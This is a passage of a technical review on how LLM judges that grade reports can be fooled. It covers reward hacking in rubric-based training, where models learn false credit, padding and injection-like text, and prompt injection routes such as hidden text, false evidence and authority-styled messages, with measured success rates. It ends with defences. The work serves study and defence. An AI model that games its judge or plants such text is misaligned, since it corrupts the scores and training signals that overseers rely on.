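The score from the training rubric is a poor measure of progress because training is bound to raise it, as *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) points out. Researchers need a second measure that the model isn't training on. Having experts grade every stage of a run is expensive, so the experiments here that track scores step by step use stronger models instead. If the second judge is stricter by a fixed amount, its curve will be lower but have the same shape, so a fixed bias can't make one curve fall while the other rises. This is why *Rubric Dropout* (2026) treats a growing gap between the curves as the sign of reward hacking.

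Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked this gap in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Their reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each with a macro F1 of about 0.80 against human graders. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of criteria newly credited to the model that all three panel members rejected.

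| Training judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the model was mostly learning to get false credit. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the training judge's score rose almost to the end. With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score was still improving at the last check. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting one of two required elements or crediting a claim that the answer only implied, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

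A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more of the required points but were less factually correct, relevant and concise than the original's.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found that judges worked better for training when they reasoned before answering. Training with judges that didn't reason ended in severe reward hacking, whereas training with reasoning judges raised the score from a stronger reference model as well as the judges' own scores. The reference was itself a language model, so a trick that raised both scores would have looked like real progress.

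Error rates measured before training may not apply later. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) trained a model to show clothes on pictures of people. The judge failed 11% of rubric items at the start, 3% when the reward peaked and 19% by the end. The paper attributes this partly to the judge treating images of similar quality differently. A correction based on the first few steps would then be wrong for the rest of the run.

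### Easy points and missing essentials

Even correct verdicts can train a model badly if the scoring formula lets the model make up for failing an essential criterion by meeting easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this for medical advice. Training a small Qwen model on weighted sums of criteria raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer clearly says that the user needs urgent care, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model applied both sets of criteria, so the fall does not directly measure doctors' opinions.

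The researchers had found the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. After training, answers were four times as long, and in one case the advice to call an ambulance came after more than 2,000 characters. Cutting the answers by 42% did not restore the physicians' score, so length wasn't the main cause of the drop.

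Grouping the criteria helped more. A group earned points only if the answer met every criterion in it and avoided a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. The physicians' score rose to 36.8 and the rubric score to 35.0. Both were higher than with the weighted sum, but the physicians' score was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. In the flood rubric, the operator could group the sourcing criterion with the ban on contradicted figures, so that a tidy layout and a list of price years couldn't make up for invented costs.

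A single score for a whole answer also rewards its bad parts and can penalise its good ones. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems. In solutions with a correct final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but would still be rewarded, and in those with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct but would be penalised. Rubric rewards for whole answers also taught models to display effort, and 48.1% of attempts at one competition's problems got stuck in repeated self-correction. Scoring each step separately reduced this to 26.5%. A training reward for the flood pipeline could similarly score a first-stage agent's correct note separately from the bad report it ended up in.

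### Near-empty answers

In the most extreme failures, judges pass answers that have no content. In one training run described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the model stopped solving problems and wrote only a stock opening phrase, which its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, consistently marked as correct. Some judges accepted a single punctuation mark. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, such false passes reached rates of 80% to 90% in the worst cases, and the affected judges included GPT-4o and Claude 4 as well as open models.

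These judges were deciding whether a short answer was correct. An empty report has fewer chances to pass under a rubric with twenty specific criteria, but the score from one wrong verdict could still be enough to start training in the wrong direction. The researchers retrained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on additional data that targeted this weakness, and the retrained judges accepted near-empty answers less often. An operator can also reject such answers with a deterministic length check before calling the judge, but that check won't stop a full-length report that only claims to have met the criteria.

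## Who can write to the judge's input?

A model in training can learn to mislead its judge without anyone planning it. People can also mislead a judge deliberately if they can get text into its packet. In the flood pipeline, these people include anyone who wrote a web page that a first-stage agent opens.

### Instructions and material in one text

A judge receives its packet, including the rubric and the report, as a single sequence of tokens and processes all of it in the same way. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces prompt injection to this design. Databases have a similar weakness when text typed into a web form can run as a command in SQL, a database language. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Language models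 have no such separation, and David C thinks the problem may never be fully fixed. In one of the post's examples, a recruiter uses a model to judge CVs against a job's requirements, and a candidate hides text in a CV instructing the model to approve it.

Telephone networks once had the same flaw. Control signals shared a line with callers' voices, so people could operate the switches by whistling. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes how engineers fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s.

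Model developers use special tags to separate the operator's instructions, the user's message, the output of tools and the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to give each a different authority. But the tags work only as well as the model has learned to distinguish them. To measure this, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity while it read identical web text under different tags. They then gave the model a conversation about gardening in which every passage had the user's tag. The model went by how the text sounded, and where a passage was in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifier put the probability that it was that reasoning at 85% on average.

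In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2% where the classifiers measured the least to 70% where they measured the most. Ye and colleagues did not test judges, but a judge's packet seems especially prone to such confusion, because a rubric lists requirements and a flood report may well list some too, such as the standards a new sea wall has to meet.

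A judge can't ignore every instruction in the report. *RAISED* (2026) makes this point about agents, which sometimes have to follow a web page's directions to finish a task, for example by entering a confirmation code. Similarly, a note under a table in the flood report may tell readers to treat all costs as 2020 prices. The judge needs that note to grade the price-year criterion, but it must not let the report change what the criterion requires.

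### Who writes each part of the packet

| Part of the packet | Who writes it | Whose words can end up in it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and rubric | The operator, and the supplier of the judging service if it adds its own instructions | Authors of documents from which a model drafted the criteria |
| User's request | The user | Anyone whose text the user pasted in |
| Reference answer | The operator or an expert | Authors of the sources behind it |
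| Report | The second-stage agent | First-stage agents and the authors of the pages they read |
| Quoted notes | The first-stage agents | Authors of the pages |
| Source pages | Their authors | Commenters, advertisers and anyone else who can post there |
| Tool calls and results | The agent writes the calls, and a search engine, database or program returns the results | Anyone whose page, record or file the tool reads |
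| File names and hidden data in files | Whoever made the file, often the graded agent | Authors of any files the agent downloaded |
| Earlier judges' reasons | The earlier judge | Everyone who could write to that judge's packet |

Even the rubric is trusted text only if the operator wrote it without outside material. When models extract criteria from published papers, as in the work of Goel and colleagues, a paper's author can indirectly influence the grading. Small changes to a rubric can also be hard to notice. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an experiment in which edited rubrics steered a judge's verdicts on chosen subjects while its agreement with people on the usual test stayed high. Independent evaluators rated the edited rubrics higher than the original. In another study they cover, attacks on the judge's instructions had a success rate that was on average 15 percentage points higher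 than that of attacks in the graded text. However, far fewer people can edit the instructions.

The supplier of the judging service can do more than add text. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a public agency that uses a model to score grant applications. An insider or a supplier could substitute another model or rubric, change a score afterwards, or remove passages from an application before the model reads it. Removing text can be as effective as adding it. If someone cuts the sentence with the wrong cost from the flood report's packet, the judge will pass the report on the truth criterion.

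Some text reaches the judge without any human reader seeing it. Bicakci lists white letters on a white page, comment fields and PDF keywords. A program that extracts text for a model may include all of these. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) plant text where command-line agents will come across it, including in file names, configuration files, compressed archives and program output.

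An agent can write to the judge's input through the output of its code, which is easy to mistake for independent evidence. PaperBench's judge, for example, reads the log from running the agent's code. The log accurately records what the code printed, but the agent can make its code print anything.

A judge that explains its verdict often quotes the report, and the quotation carries untrusted text into the next judge's input. This is easy to miss because the explanation comes from the operator's own system and so looks trustworthy.

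### From a web page to the judge

Suppose the contractor that built a sea wall publishes a page about the project and includes a paragraph addressed to any model grading a report that cites the page. That paragraph must pass through several steps before it reaches the judge.

A program converts the page into text for the first-stage agent. The result ranges from heavily simplified text to almost raw page code, so *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tests models on several such versions. Simplifying a page may remove comments in its code, but conversion doesn't reliably remove text that people can't see. In the PDF tests in Wang's *Kill-Chain Canaries* (2026), tiny white text survived extraction and appeared before the visible text in the output.

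The paragraph is most likely to disappear at the next step, when the first-stage agent writes its note. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) points out that models usually paraphrase what they store instead of copying it. Wang put a unique code into each injected text and checked whether it appeared in an agent's summary of a web page. The code appeared in all 16 summaries by GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat, in 3 of 20 by GPT-5-mini, and in none of 40 by two Claude 4.5 models. All these models are at least a year old, but the range suggests that the choice of first-stage model matters a great deal.

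The experiment may make summarising look safer than it is. Its injected text asked for an email to a stranger, which doesn't belong in a summary of the page, whereas the contractor's paragraph could be about the sea wall. A summary could also drop the code but keep the meaning.

An injected instruction can remain in a summary without the model that reads the summary acting on it. In a very small test, with three runs for each pair of models, GPT-4o-mini never acted on an injected instruction after reading its own summary, but did every time after reading DeepSeek's. Wang suggests that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it, though the test can't confirm this.

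The second-stage agent condenses the text again when it merges the notes. Most of the text that survives both steps is text a careful writer would not alter, such as quotations, page titles, names and entries in a list of sources. A rubric can make text more likely to survive. If a criterion requires a quotation to support each claim in the report, an agent that copies the contractor's sentence exactly is doing what the operator asked.

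A program then copies the report into the packet unchanged. If the operator has also attached passages from the source pages so that the judge can check the citations, the contractor's paragraph can reach the judge even if both agents left it out. Attaching source passages makes a judge more accurate, but it also gives outsiders the most direct route to it.

A low survival rate at each step offers limited protection when a pipeline reads many pages. Suppose 15% of notes keep an injected text and half of the reports keep it from the note. The chance that one page's text reaches the judge through the report is 0.15 × 0.5, or 7.5%. If ten pages contain such text and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

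1 − 0.925¹⁰ = 54%

An injected text can also include an instruction to pass it on. In *CARI* (2026), a coding agent that had read such a text wrote it into a new test file. A fresh agent used the file, followed the instruction and created another file for the next agent. The agents passed the text on in all five handoffs, although they shared only the files. This shows that such a chain is possible, but is little evidence of how often one would form.

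Operators often filter for injected text only where outside material enters the system. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, point out that such a filter never inspects the messages agents send each other. They tested a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. Instructions in one agent's output made another exceed its role in up to 36% of attempts with the most susceptible of three older models.

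The agents that pass text along to the judge may also behave normally. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) separates injected instructions that apply to any reader from those that apply only under a stated condition. If the condition is that the reader is grading a report, the instruction doesn't apply to a first-stage agent. That agent only has to copy the text for the instruction to reach the judge, so watching the agents for strange actions won't reveal it.

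### What the writer wants

The most obvious aim of manipulating a judge is a higher score. The contractor wants a favourable report to pass, a company wants its agent to rank well, and an agent in training receives a larger reward when it scores higher. *The Devil is in the Context* distinguishes injections that change what an agent does from those that change only what it writes. An attack on a judge without tools belongs to the second group, because the judge can only write.

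A writer may instead try to lower a rival's score. Models can learn to do this in training without any human attacker. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found that a model trained against a judge began restating the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met and the competing answer might not. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, tended to treat these as the user's real requirements. The trained model also produced many passages that resembled prompt injections.

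The third aim is to change the judge's stated reasons, even if the verdict stays the same. A page's author might want the judge to blame a failed report on the agent's arithmetic instead of the page's false figure. If the graded agent stores lessons from the judge's reasons, as in Deng and colleagues' system, one false reason could affect many later reports. An operator who monitors only the scores would not see the false reason.

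### Commands and false evidence

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, divides attacks on judges into two classes. An instructive attack gives the judge a command. A content attack changes the verdict by manipulating the material being judged, for instance by supplying false evidence. The flood report might include a claim that all its cost figures have passed an automatic check that never ran.

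A command is meant to replace the criterion, whereas false evidence gives the judge a false reason to mark the criterion as met. A judge that resisted every command could still accept the claim about the check. To verify that claim, it would have to look for the check in the trajectory or run it again.

A judge may pass a failed run even when its input contains evidence of the failure. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote only the reasoning in 800 recorded runs by web agents, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one run, an agent had to book a stay from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. The judge noticed the mistake when it read the original reasoning, which stated only the date the agent needed. The same judge passed the run when the rewritten reasoning claimed that the website had confirmed the right date. Across the nine judges tested, false claims of progress caused more false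 passes on average than a confident or careful tone did.

A summary is also more likely to retain false evidence than a command. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a document that presents entering a password on a fraudulent site as standard procedure. The agent stores this as a fact about the network, and the document contains no explicit command for a filter to find. In the flood pipeline, a page might claim that auditors have confirmed a final cost of €560 million. A good first-stage agent would include that claim in its note because the report needs an auditor's confirmation.

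The judge usually can't tell whether such a claim is a lie or a mistake. The newspaper that printed €560 million as a forecast didn't mean to mislead anyone, but the figure did the same damage as a lie would have. Dealing with false evidence is therefore largely a matter of checking sources, except that someone may have chosen the false claim because the judge is likely to believe it.

### Why a judge is an unusual target

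A first-stage agent can close a suspicious page and open another, but a judge can't skip a suspicious paragraph in the report, because that paragraph may contain the error the judge is supposed to find. Having a program delete the paragraph first would change the report being graded.

If the judge grades one criterion per call, it reads the paragraph twenty times, once for each criterion, and the paragraph could change the verdict each time.

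Limiting privileges protects a judge less than it protects other agents. David C cites the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent that sorts emails from strangers can do its job without access to a payment system. But a judge's only privilege may be giving the verdict, and it has to base that verdict on text written by the party that benefits from it.

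A manipulated verdict is also hard to recognise. When an injected text took over GPT-4o-mini in Wang's tests, the agent sent an average of 1.26 reports per run, compared with 0.57 in normal runs, so a program could detect the takeover by counting reports. A judge that answers "met" instead of "unmet" takes no extra action that a program could count. If manipulation turned 50 failures among 10,000 flood reports into passes, the pass rate would rise by half a percentage point, which is within ordinary chance variation.

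The judge's explanation may not show whether injected text affected its verdict. Nguyen and colleagues count an agent as compromised only if injected text influenced its actions or decisions, not if the agent merely noticed or quoted the text. An operator can see that an agent deleted a file, but to tell whether a judge was compromised, the operator would have to know what the verdict would have been without the text.

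One verdict can affect many later decisions. Paul and Nandy describe a compliance agent, in effect a judge, that reads an injected text and approves something it should have stopped. The coordinating agent then passes the approval on without checking it again. When a verdict decides whether a new version of the flood pipeline is deployed, a mistake affects every later user. Training can make the effect permanent. In the experiment with edited rubrics that Al Masoud and colleagues describe, models trained on the judge's verdicts acquired its bias, even on subjects the edits had not targeted.

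A judge with no tools can't send emails or delete files, so manipulating it does less immediate damage than manipulating most agents. The immediate damage is limited to a wrong verdict or explanation. A judge that opens pages and runs code has the weaknesses of both a judge and an agent with tools.

### One report or two

Al Masoud and colleagues report that short phrases designed to raise the score of any text worked better against judges that score one output than against judges that compare two. In a comparison, the same phrase has to make the judge prefer the first answer when the attacker's text comes first and the second answer when it comes second. But comparison is not a general defence, since other attacks in their survey target judges that choose among several answers.

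When a judge scores flood reports one at a time, in separate inputs, text in one report can't lower another's score. In a comparison, the judge's input contains both reports, so each can include text about the other or about how to compare them.

Manipulation is also harder when an injected text has to change more verdicts. If a report needs to meet sixteen of twenty criteria to pass but meets only fourteen, the text has to change at least two verdicts, which come from separate calls if the operator grades one criterion at a time. In a comparison of two reports, changing one verdict is enough, however much better the other report is. If the operator runs the comparison in both orders and accepts a winner only when the verdicts agree, the text has to change both.

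Two second-stage agents working from the same forty notes may both copy the contractor's paragraph. If the judge scores their reports separately, both scores could be inflated, whereas in a direct comparison the effects of the two copies would tend to cancel out. If only one agent copies the paragraph, its report gains an advantage under either method. An operator who then releases the higher-scoring agent may have chosen the one that is worse at leaving such text out.

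## How often has manipulation of a judge worked?

Measured success rates range from almost zero to 100%. Much of the spread comes from the choice of judge. Small and older models usually followed an instruction hidden in the text they graded, while several of the strongest recent models mostly ignored a plain command. Much of the remaining spread comes from the wording of the injected text, the task and how the researchers defined success.

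### Counting successes

Most experiments report an attack success rate:

attack success rate = manipulated inputs on which the judge does what the attacker wanted / all manipulated inputs

This figure means little without a no-attack baseline, the share of the same inputs on which the judge gives the wanted result without an attack. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had many models review papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Simple hidden instructions raised acceptance rates to as high as 100%, but many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without them. For those models, the instructions could have turned fewer than one in twenty recommendations into acceptances.

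If a is the success rate, b is the baseline and the manipulation never backfires, then the share of changeable verdicts that it changed is:

(a − b) / (1 − b)

Suppose the judge passes 62% of flood reports, and 81% of the same reports once the sea-wall contractor's paragraph is added. The attack success rate is 81%, but the paragraph turned only half of the fails into passes, since (0.81 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.5.

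### Tests on small and older judges

In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) tested five judges on four tasks: predicting which answer people prefer, grading answers to search queries, comparing chatbots and reviewing code. They tried four kinds of attack, each on 50 inputs per task. An attack counted as a success if it moved the score by at least two points or reversed a comparison.

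| Judge | Least effective attack | Most effective attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.7% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.5% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4 | 28.6% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 42.9% |

The first three are open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and the other two date from 2023 and early 2024. The highest rates mostly came from text that a program had improved by trial and error. Researchers have used this approach against judges since 2024, and it reached rates of 89% to 99% in one study that Al Masoud and colleagues cover.

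Success rates also varied by task. The simplest attack, a direct command, succeeded in 63.4% of cases when the judge predicted human preferences and in 38.9% when it reviewed code. Maloyan and Namiot suggest that subjective judgments are easier to manipulate. If so, a flood criterion with a fixed threshold should be harder to manipulate than one about whether the report is convincing, but they did not test such rubrics.

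Attacks succeeded more often when inserted into the judge's instructions than into the graded text. The direct command succeeded in 58.7% of cases in the instructions and 42.3% in the graded text. For the other three kinds of attack, the gap was 11.5 to 15.3 percentage points.

An attacker doesn't need to know which judge the operator uses. Text that worked on one open model also worked on another 50% to 63% of the time, depending on the kind of attack. Text that worked on open models also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus 22% to 35% of the time.

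These percentages are best read as approximate. With 200 yes/no outcomes for each judge and attack, every rate should be a multiple of half a percentage point, but 48.7% and most of the others are not. The average over the five judges should also equal the average over the four tasks, yet for the direct command these averages are about 49% and 51%. Maloyan's thesis of October 2026 repeats these rates, so it isn't a replication, but it gives wider margins of error. For the direct command against Claude 3 Opus, the margin grows from 3.1 to 6.3 points.

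In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used texts closer in length to a research report. In one of their four tasks, a model reviews a scientific paper and rates it from 1 to 9, and the attacker wants an 8 or a 9. They had GPT-5 write 100 papers, then added either a plain command or a message presented as coming from the conference's organisers.

| Judge | No attack | Plain command | False message from organisers |
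|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 88% | 96% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 3% | 81% | 94% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 4% | 79% | 93% |
| Apertus 8B | 3% | 77% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% | 59% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 48% | 82% |

The baselines are so low that manipulation explains almost all of these high ratings. The baseline matters more in code review, where GPT-4o approved 27% of changes both without an attack and with a plain command, so the command had no measurable effect.

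All eight judges are small or more than a year old. With 100 papers each, the margin of error is up to about ten points, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain. The gap between the small open models and the two GPT models under a plain command is too large to be due to chance.

Without defences, the attack succeeded in 92% of cases when the judge saw only a paper's abstract and in 98% when it saw the whole paper, so the longer document did not weaken it. In 90% of reviews, a single injected text both secured the high rating and kept any substantive criticism out of the list of weaknesses. If a judge grades all twenty flood criteria in one call, a manipulated verdict may therefore not stand out from the other nineteen.

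### Stronger judges

Results for newer models are better, though uneven. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, ran about 40,000 gradings of 72 student papers and 72 research papers. Each judge gave 0 to 2 points on each of five criteria, such as structure and use of evidence. The judges graded the original of each paper and six versions with a short or long command at the beginning, middle or end. Each judge graded every version ten times, so the researchers could separate the command's effect from ordinary variation between gradings.

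The commands raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Claude's scores barely changed, and GPT-5.2's changed only slightly. Gemini's rose by more than ten percentage points on research papers when the long command came at the beginning or in the middle. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that Wanjura and colleagues included for comparison, scored manipulated papers nearly 20 percentage points higher on average.

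An average rise of 2.6 points could mean that every paper gained a little or that a few gained a lot. A few large gains would be more serious for a release gate, because they can turn a failing report into a passing one.

The judges rarely mentioned the injected command, even when they resisted it. The three stronger models mentioned it in 1.4% of gradings, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.1%. An operator who reads the flood judge's explanations will therefore miss most attempts, including the failed ones that would have given early warning.

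In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 898 papers from three machine-learning conferences. They hid a command in the papers that a person would see as an ordinary notice. Among the papers each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, they counted how many reached at least 8 with the command added. The table shows eight of the twelve models.

| Judge | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
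|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 70.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 47.4% | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A recent release date does not guarantee that a judge will resist manipulation, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.5-9B came out in 2026. Small size is not always a weakness either, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini are the cheaper models in their families.

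The zeros for GPT-5.4 mini partly reflect its strictness. It had scored at least 99% of the original papers below 8, so a paper needed an unusually large rise to count. Counting any rise in score, the command succeeded on 8% to 22% of its papers. Some of those rises may be due to chance, which can't be ruled out because Li and colleagues did not regrade the same papers with a harmless notice in place of the command. The generous judges' figures are based on few papers, because few started with a score below 8. Gemini 3 Flash had scored fewer than one in seven of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8, so its last figure is based on about 40 papers.

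Li and colleagues also found fewer negative remarks in about a third of GPT-5.4's reviews and nearly two-fifths of Claude Haiku 4.5's, and concluded that the command softened criticism even when it didn't change the score. That may be right, but some reviews would contain fewer negative remarks on a second run even without the command.

GPT-5.6 did much worse in Liu and colleagues' tests. Their false message from an authority succeeded in 61% of cases, against a baseline of 8%. The 61% is an average across paper review, résumé screening, code review and email summarising. The rate for paper review alone could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the average isn't comparable with the figures in the table.

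The difference in wording may explain much of the conflict. Li and colleagues used a bare command. Wanjura and colleagues tested a long command, worded to override all other instructions, that gave no reason for a high score. Liu and colleagues wrote their message as if it came from someone entitled to decide, and added invented evidence of the paper's merit. In their résumé task, GPT-4.1 followed a plain command in 18% of cases and a message falsely attributed to an authority in 98%.

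A test outside grading supports the same conclusion. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), models wrote compliance documents from manipulated material. With GPT-4o, attempts to override the instructions succeeded in 30% of trials, and attempts to falsify the content succeeded in every trial. With Claude Sonnet 5, the average success rate over all kinds of attack was 10.7%. Overriding its instructions never worked and three other kinds succeeded at most 5% of the time, so at least one remaining kind must have worked considerably more often.

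Researchers disagree about where injected text works best. Gemini 3 Flash was most susceptible to a command at the end of a paper, which led 87% of low-scoring papers to reach a score of at least 8. A command at the end had little or no effect on Gemini 3 Pro. The two experiments also used different wording and papers, so neither shows that an operator can safely check only one part of a report.

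### Peer review outside the laboratory

People tried to influence models this way before the practice reached scientific publishing. In *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, Schneier (2025) points to hidden instructions in résumés and recalls that in early 2023 the researcher Mark Riedl convinced Microsoft's Bing chatbot that he was an expert on time travel.

In July 2025, journalists found hidden instructions in research papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before or alongside formal review. According to Pangea's *The Hidden Influence*, the newspaper Nikkei Asia identified authors from 14 institutions in eight countries. Zhicheng Lin later analysed 18 such manuscripts.

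These papers are evidence only of attempts. To change a decision, the text had to be in the version sent to the reviewer, the reviewer had to give that version to a model, and the model had to follow the text. The published counts don't measure how often any of these steps happened.

*Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in Cursor, the newspaper of Eindhoven University of Technology, describes a test of the last step with one of the real papers. Perplexity wrote a glowing review and repeated the hidden text word for word. ChatGPT identified the paper as one of those in the news and called the text an integrity violation, but its response was far more favourable after a small change to the wording. A test of one paper on two chatbots is too small to give a success rate, but it shows that a judge that recognises one version of an attack can still be manipulated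 by another.

In *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) ran 5,600 trials on NeurIPS and ICLR papers published before November 2022. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%, and text near the beginning had more influence than later text. These rates are far above those for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the other experiments, possibly because Torrielli and colleagues tested chatbot products, which add their own instructions and extract text from files in their own way. They also counted whether the chatbot followed the instruction, which is an easier test than whether a low-scoring paper crossed a threshold.

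A medical study in *JAMA Network Open* found an even larger effect, according to Journal Metrics. It gave leading commercial models manuscripts with invisible instructions to recommend acceptance without revision, and acceptance rose from 0% to between 99.2% and 100%. Keuper also measured rates of up to 100%, but many models in that study accepted nearly everything even without manipulation.

The best evidence from real reviewing comes from conference organisers who themselves hid text in submissions. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that this text exposed hundreds of reviewers who had misused language models for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The text could expose those reviewers only if it reached their models and affected the models' output.

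This confirms that hidden text in a submission can affect the wording of a real review. It doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many other reviewers used a model that ignored the text, or removed the evidence before submitting their reviews. A model may also follow an instruction to leave a recognisable trace more readily than one to reverse its judgment about quality.

### Résumés and court filings

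In both résumé screening and the flood pipeline's release gate, the judge compares a document with written requirements and accepts or rejects it. Liu and colleagues tried their false message on résumés written by GPT-5 and on real ones. With a small open model as judge, it succeeded on every artificial résumé but on only 42% of the real ones, where the baseline was 0%. In paper review, the message succeeded on all 100 real papers. Their description of the real and artificial results as closely matching is therefore right for paper review but not for résumés. A test on artificial flood reports could exaggerate the danger, as the artificial résumés did.

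Two court filings in 2026 were unsuccessful attempts at manipulation. A screening system caught the one filed in Brazil in May, and no AI at the court read the one filed in Connecticut in July.

### From a judge's success rate to a pipeline's

All the laboratory tests here put the injected text directly into material that the model read. Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude systems in which text passes through several steps. In the flood pipeline, an outsider's text first has to reach the judge, so the chance of a manipulated verdict is:

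chance that the text reaches the judge × chance that the judge then follows it

In the earlier example, the contractor's paragraph had a 7.5% chance of getting through both agents and into the report. The overall chance that it manipulates the judge is therefore 6% if the judge follows such text 80% of the time, as the weaker models do, and about 0.4% if the judge follows it 5% of the time. But if the operator attaches the source page to the packet so that the judge can check citations, the paragraph always reaches the judge, and the chances rise to 80% and 5%.

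Multiplying the two chances probably underestimates the risk, because they are not independent. False evidence is more likely than a command to survive summarising, and judges also seem worse at resisting it.

The published rates also may not apply to a yes/no verdict on a single criterion, because most of the grading experiments measured an overall rating or recommendation. The rubric in Wanjura and colleagues' test is the closest to the flood rubric, but its five criteria concern general qualities such as clarity. A false message that a report is excellent gives a judge little reason to mark a missing city as present, though a false statement that the city's figures are in an appendix might give it one.

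### When the graded agent writes the text

A graded agent can influence the judge more directly than an outsider can, because the judge reads the agent's report word for word. The agent can also learn from its scores, as the model mentioned earlier did when it began during training to write passages resembling prompt injections.

People have also learned from scores how to manipulate judges. In a competition on the data-science website Kaggle, entrants wrote short essays designed to make several LLM judges disagree as much as possible. Maloyan and Namiot examined the leading entries and found direct commands about the score in nearly all the effective ones. The entrants set out to manipulate the judges, whereas an agent in training might produce similar text by chance and keep using it.

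The number of tries matters more for such an agent than for a job applicant or the author of a paper, who usually submits one document. If an attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A judge that resists 95% of manipulation attempts fails on about one in twenty. That may be adequate for grading papers from strangers. But a model in training that writes eight answers to each of several thousand prompts has far more than twenty tries, and each success makes similar text more common in its later answers, so the agent may still learn to manipulate the judge.

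## Which defences protect a judge?

An operator can deal with hostile text before it reaches the judge, limit its influence while the judge reads it, or look for its effects in the verdicts. Most published tests of these defences involve chatbots and agents rather than judges, so they are more useful for identifying weak defences than for predicting how often a particular judge would err.

### Keeping only the visible text

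Hidden text is the easiest kind to remove. Bicakci's design for grant evaluation, from April 2026, starts with a program that opens every layer of an application, including comments, metadata and revision history, and keeps only the text and section structure that a human reader would see. The program also stores hashes of the original and stripped files, so an auditor can check whether anyone cut or altered the application before the model read it. In the flood pipeline, the same program could strip each web page before a first-stage agent reads it, and the report before it enters the packet.

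The program then looks for wording that resembles grading instructions and for signs of hidden text, such as invisible characters. It reports its findings alongside the scores, and a suspected injection becomes a scored attribute of the evaluation. A human panel makes the funding decision.

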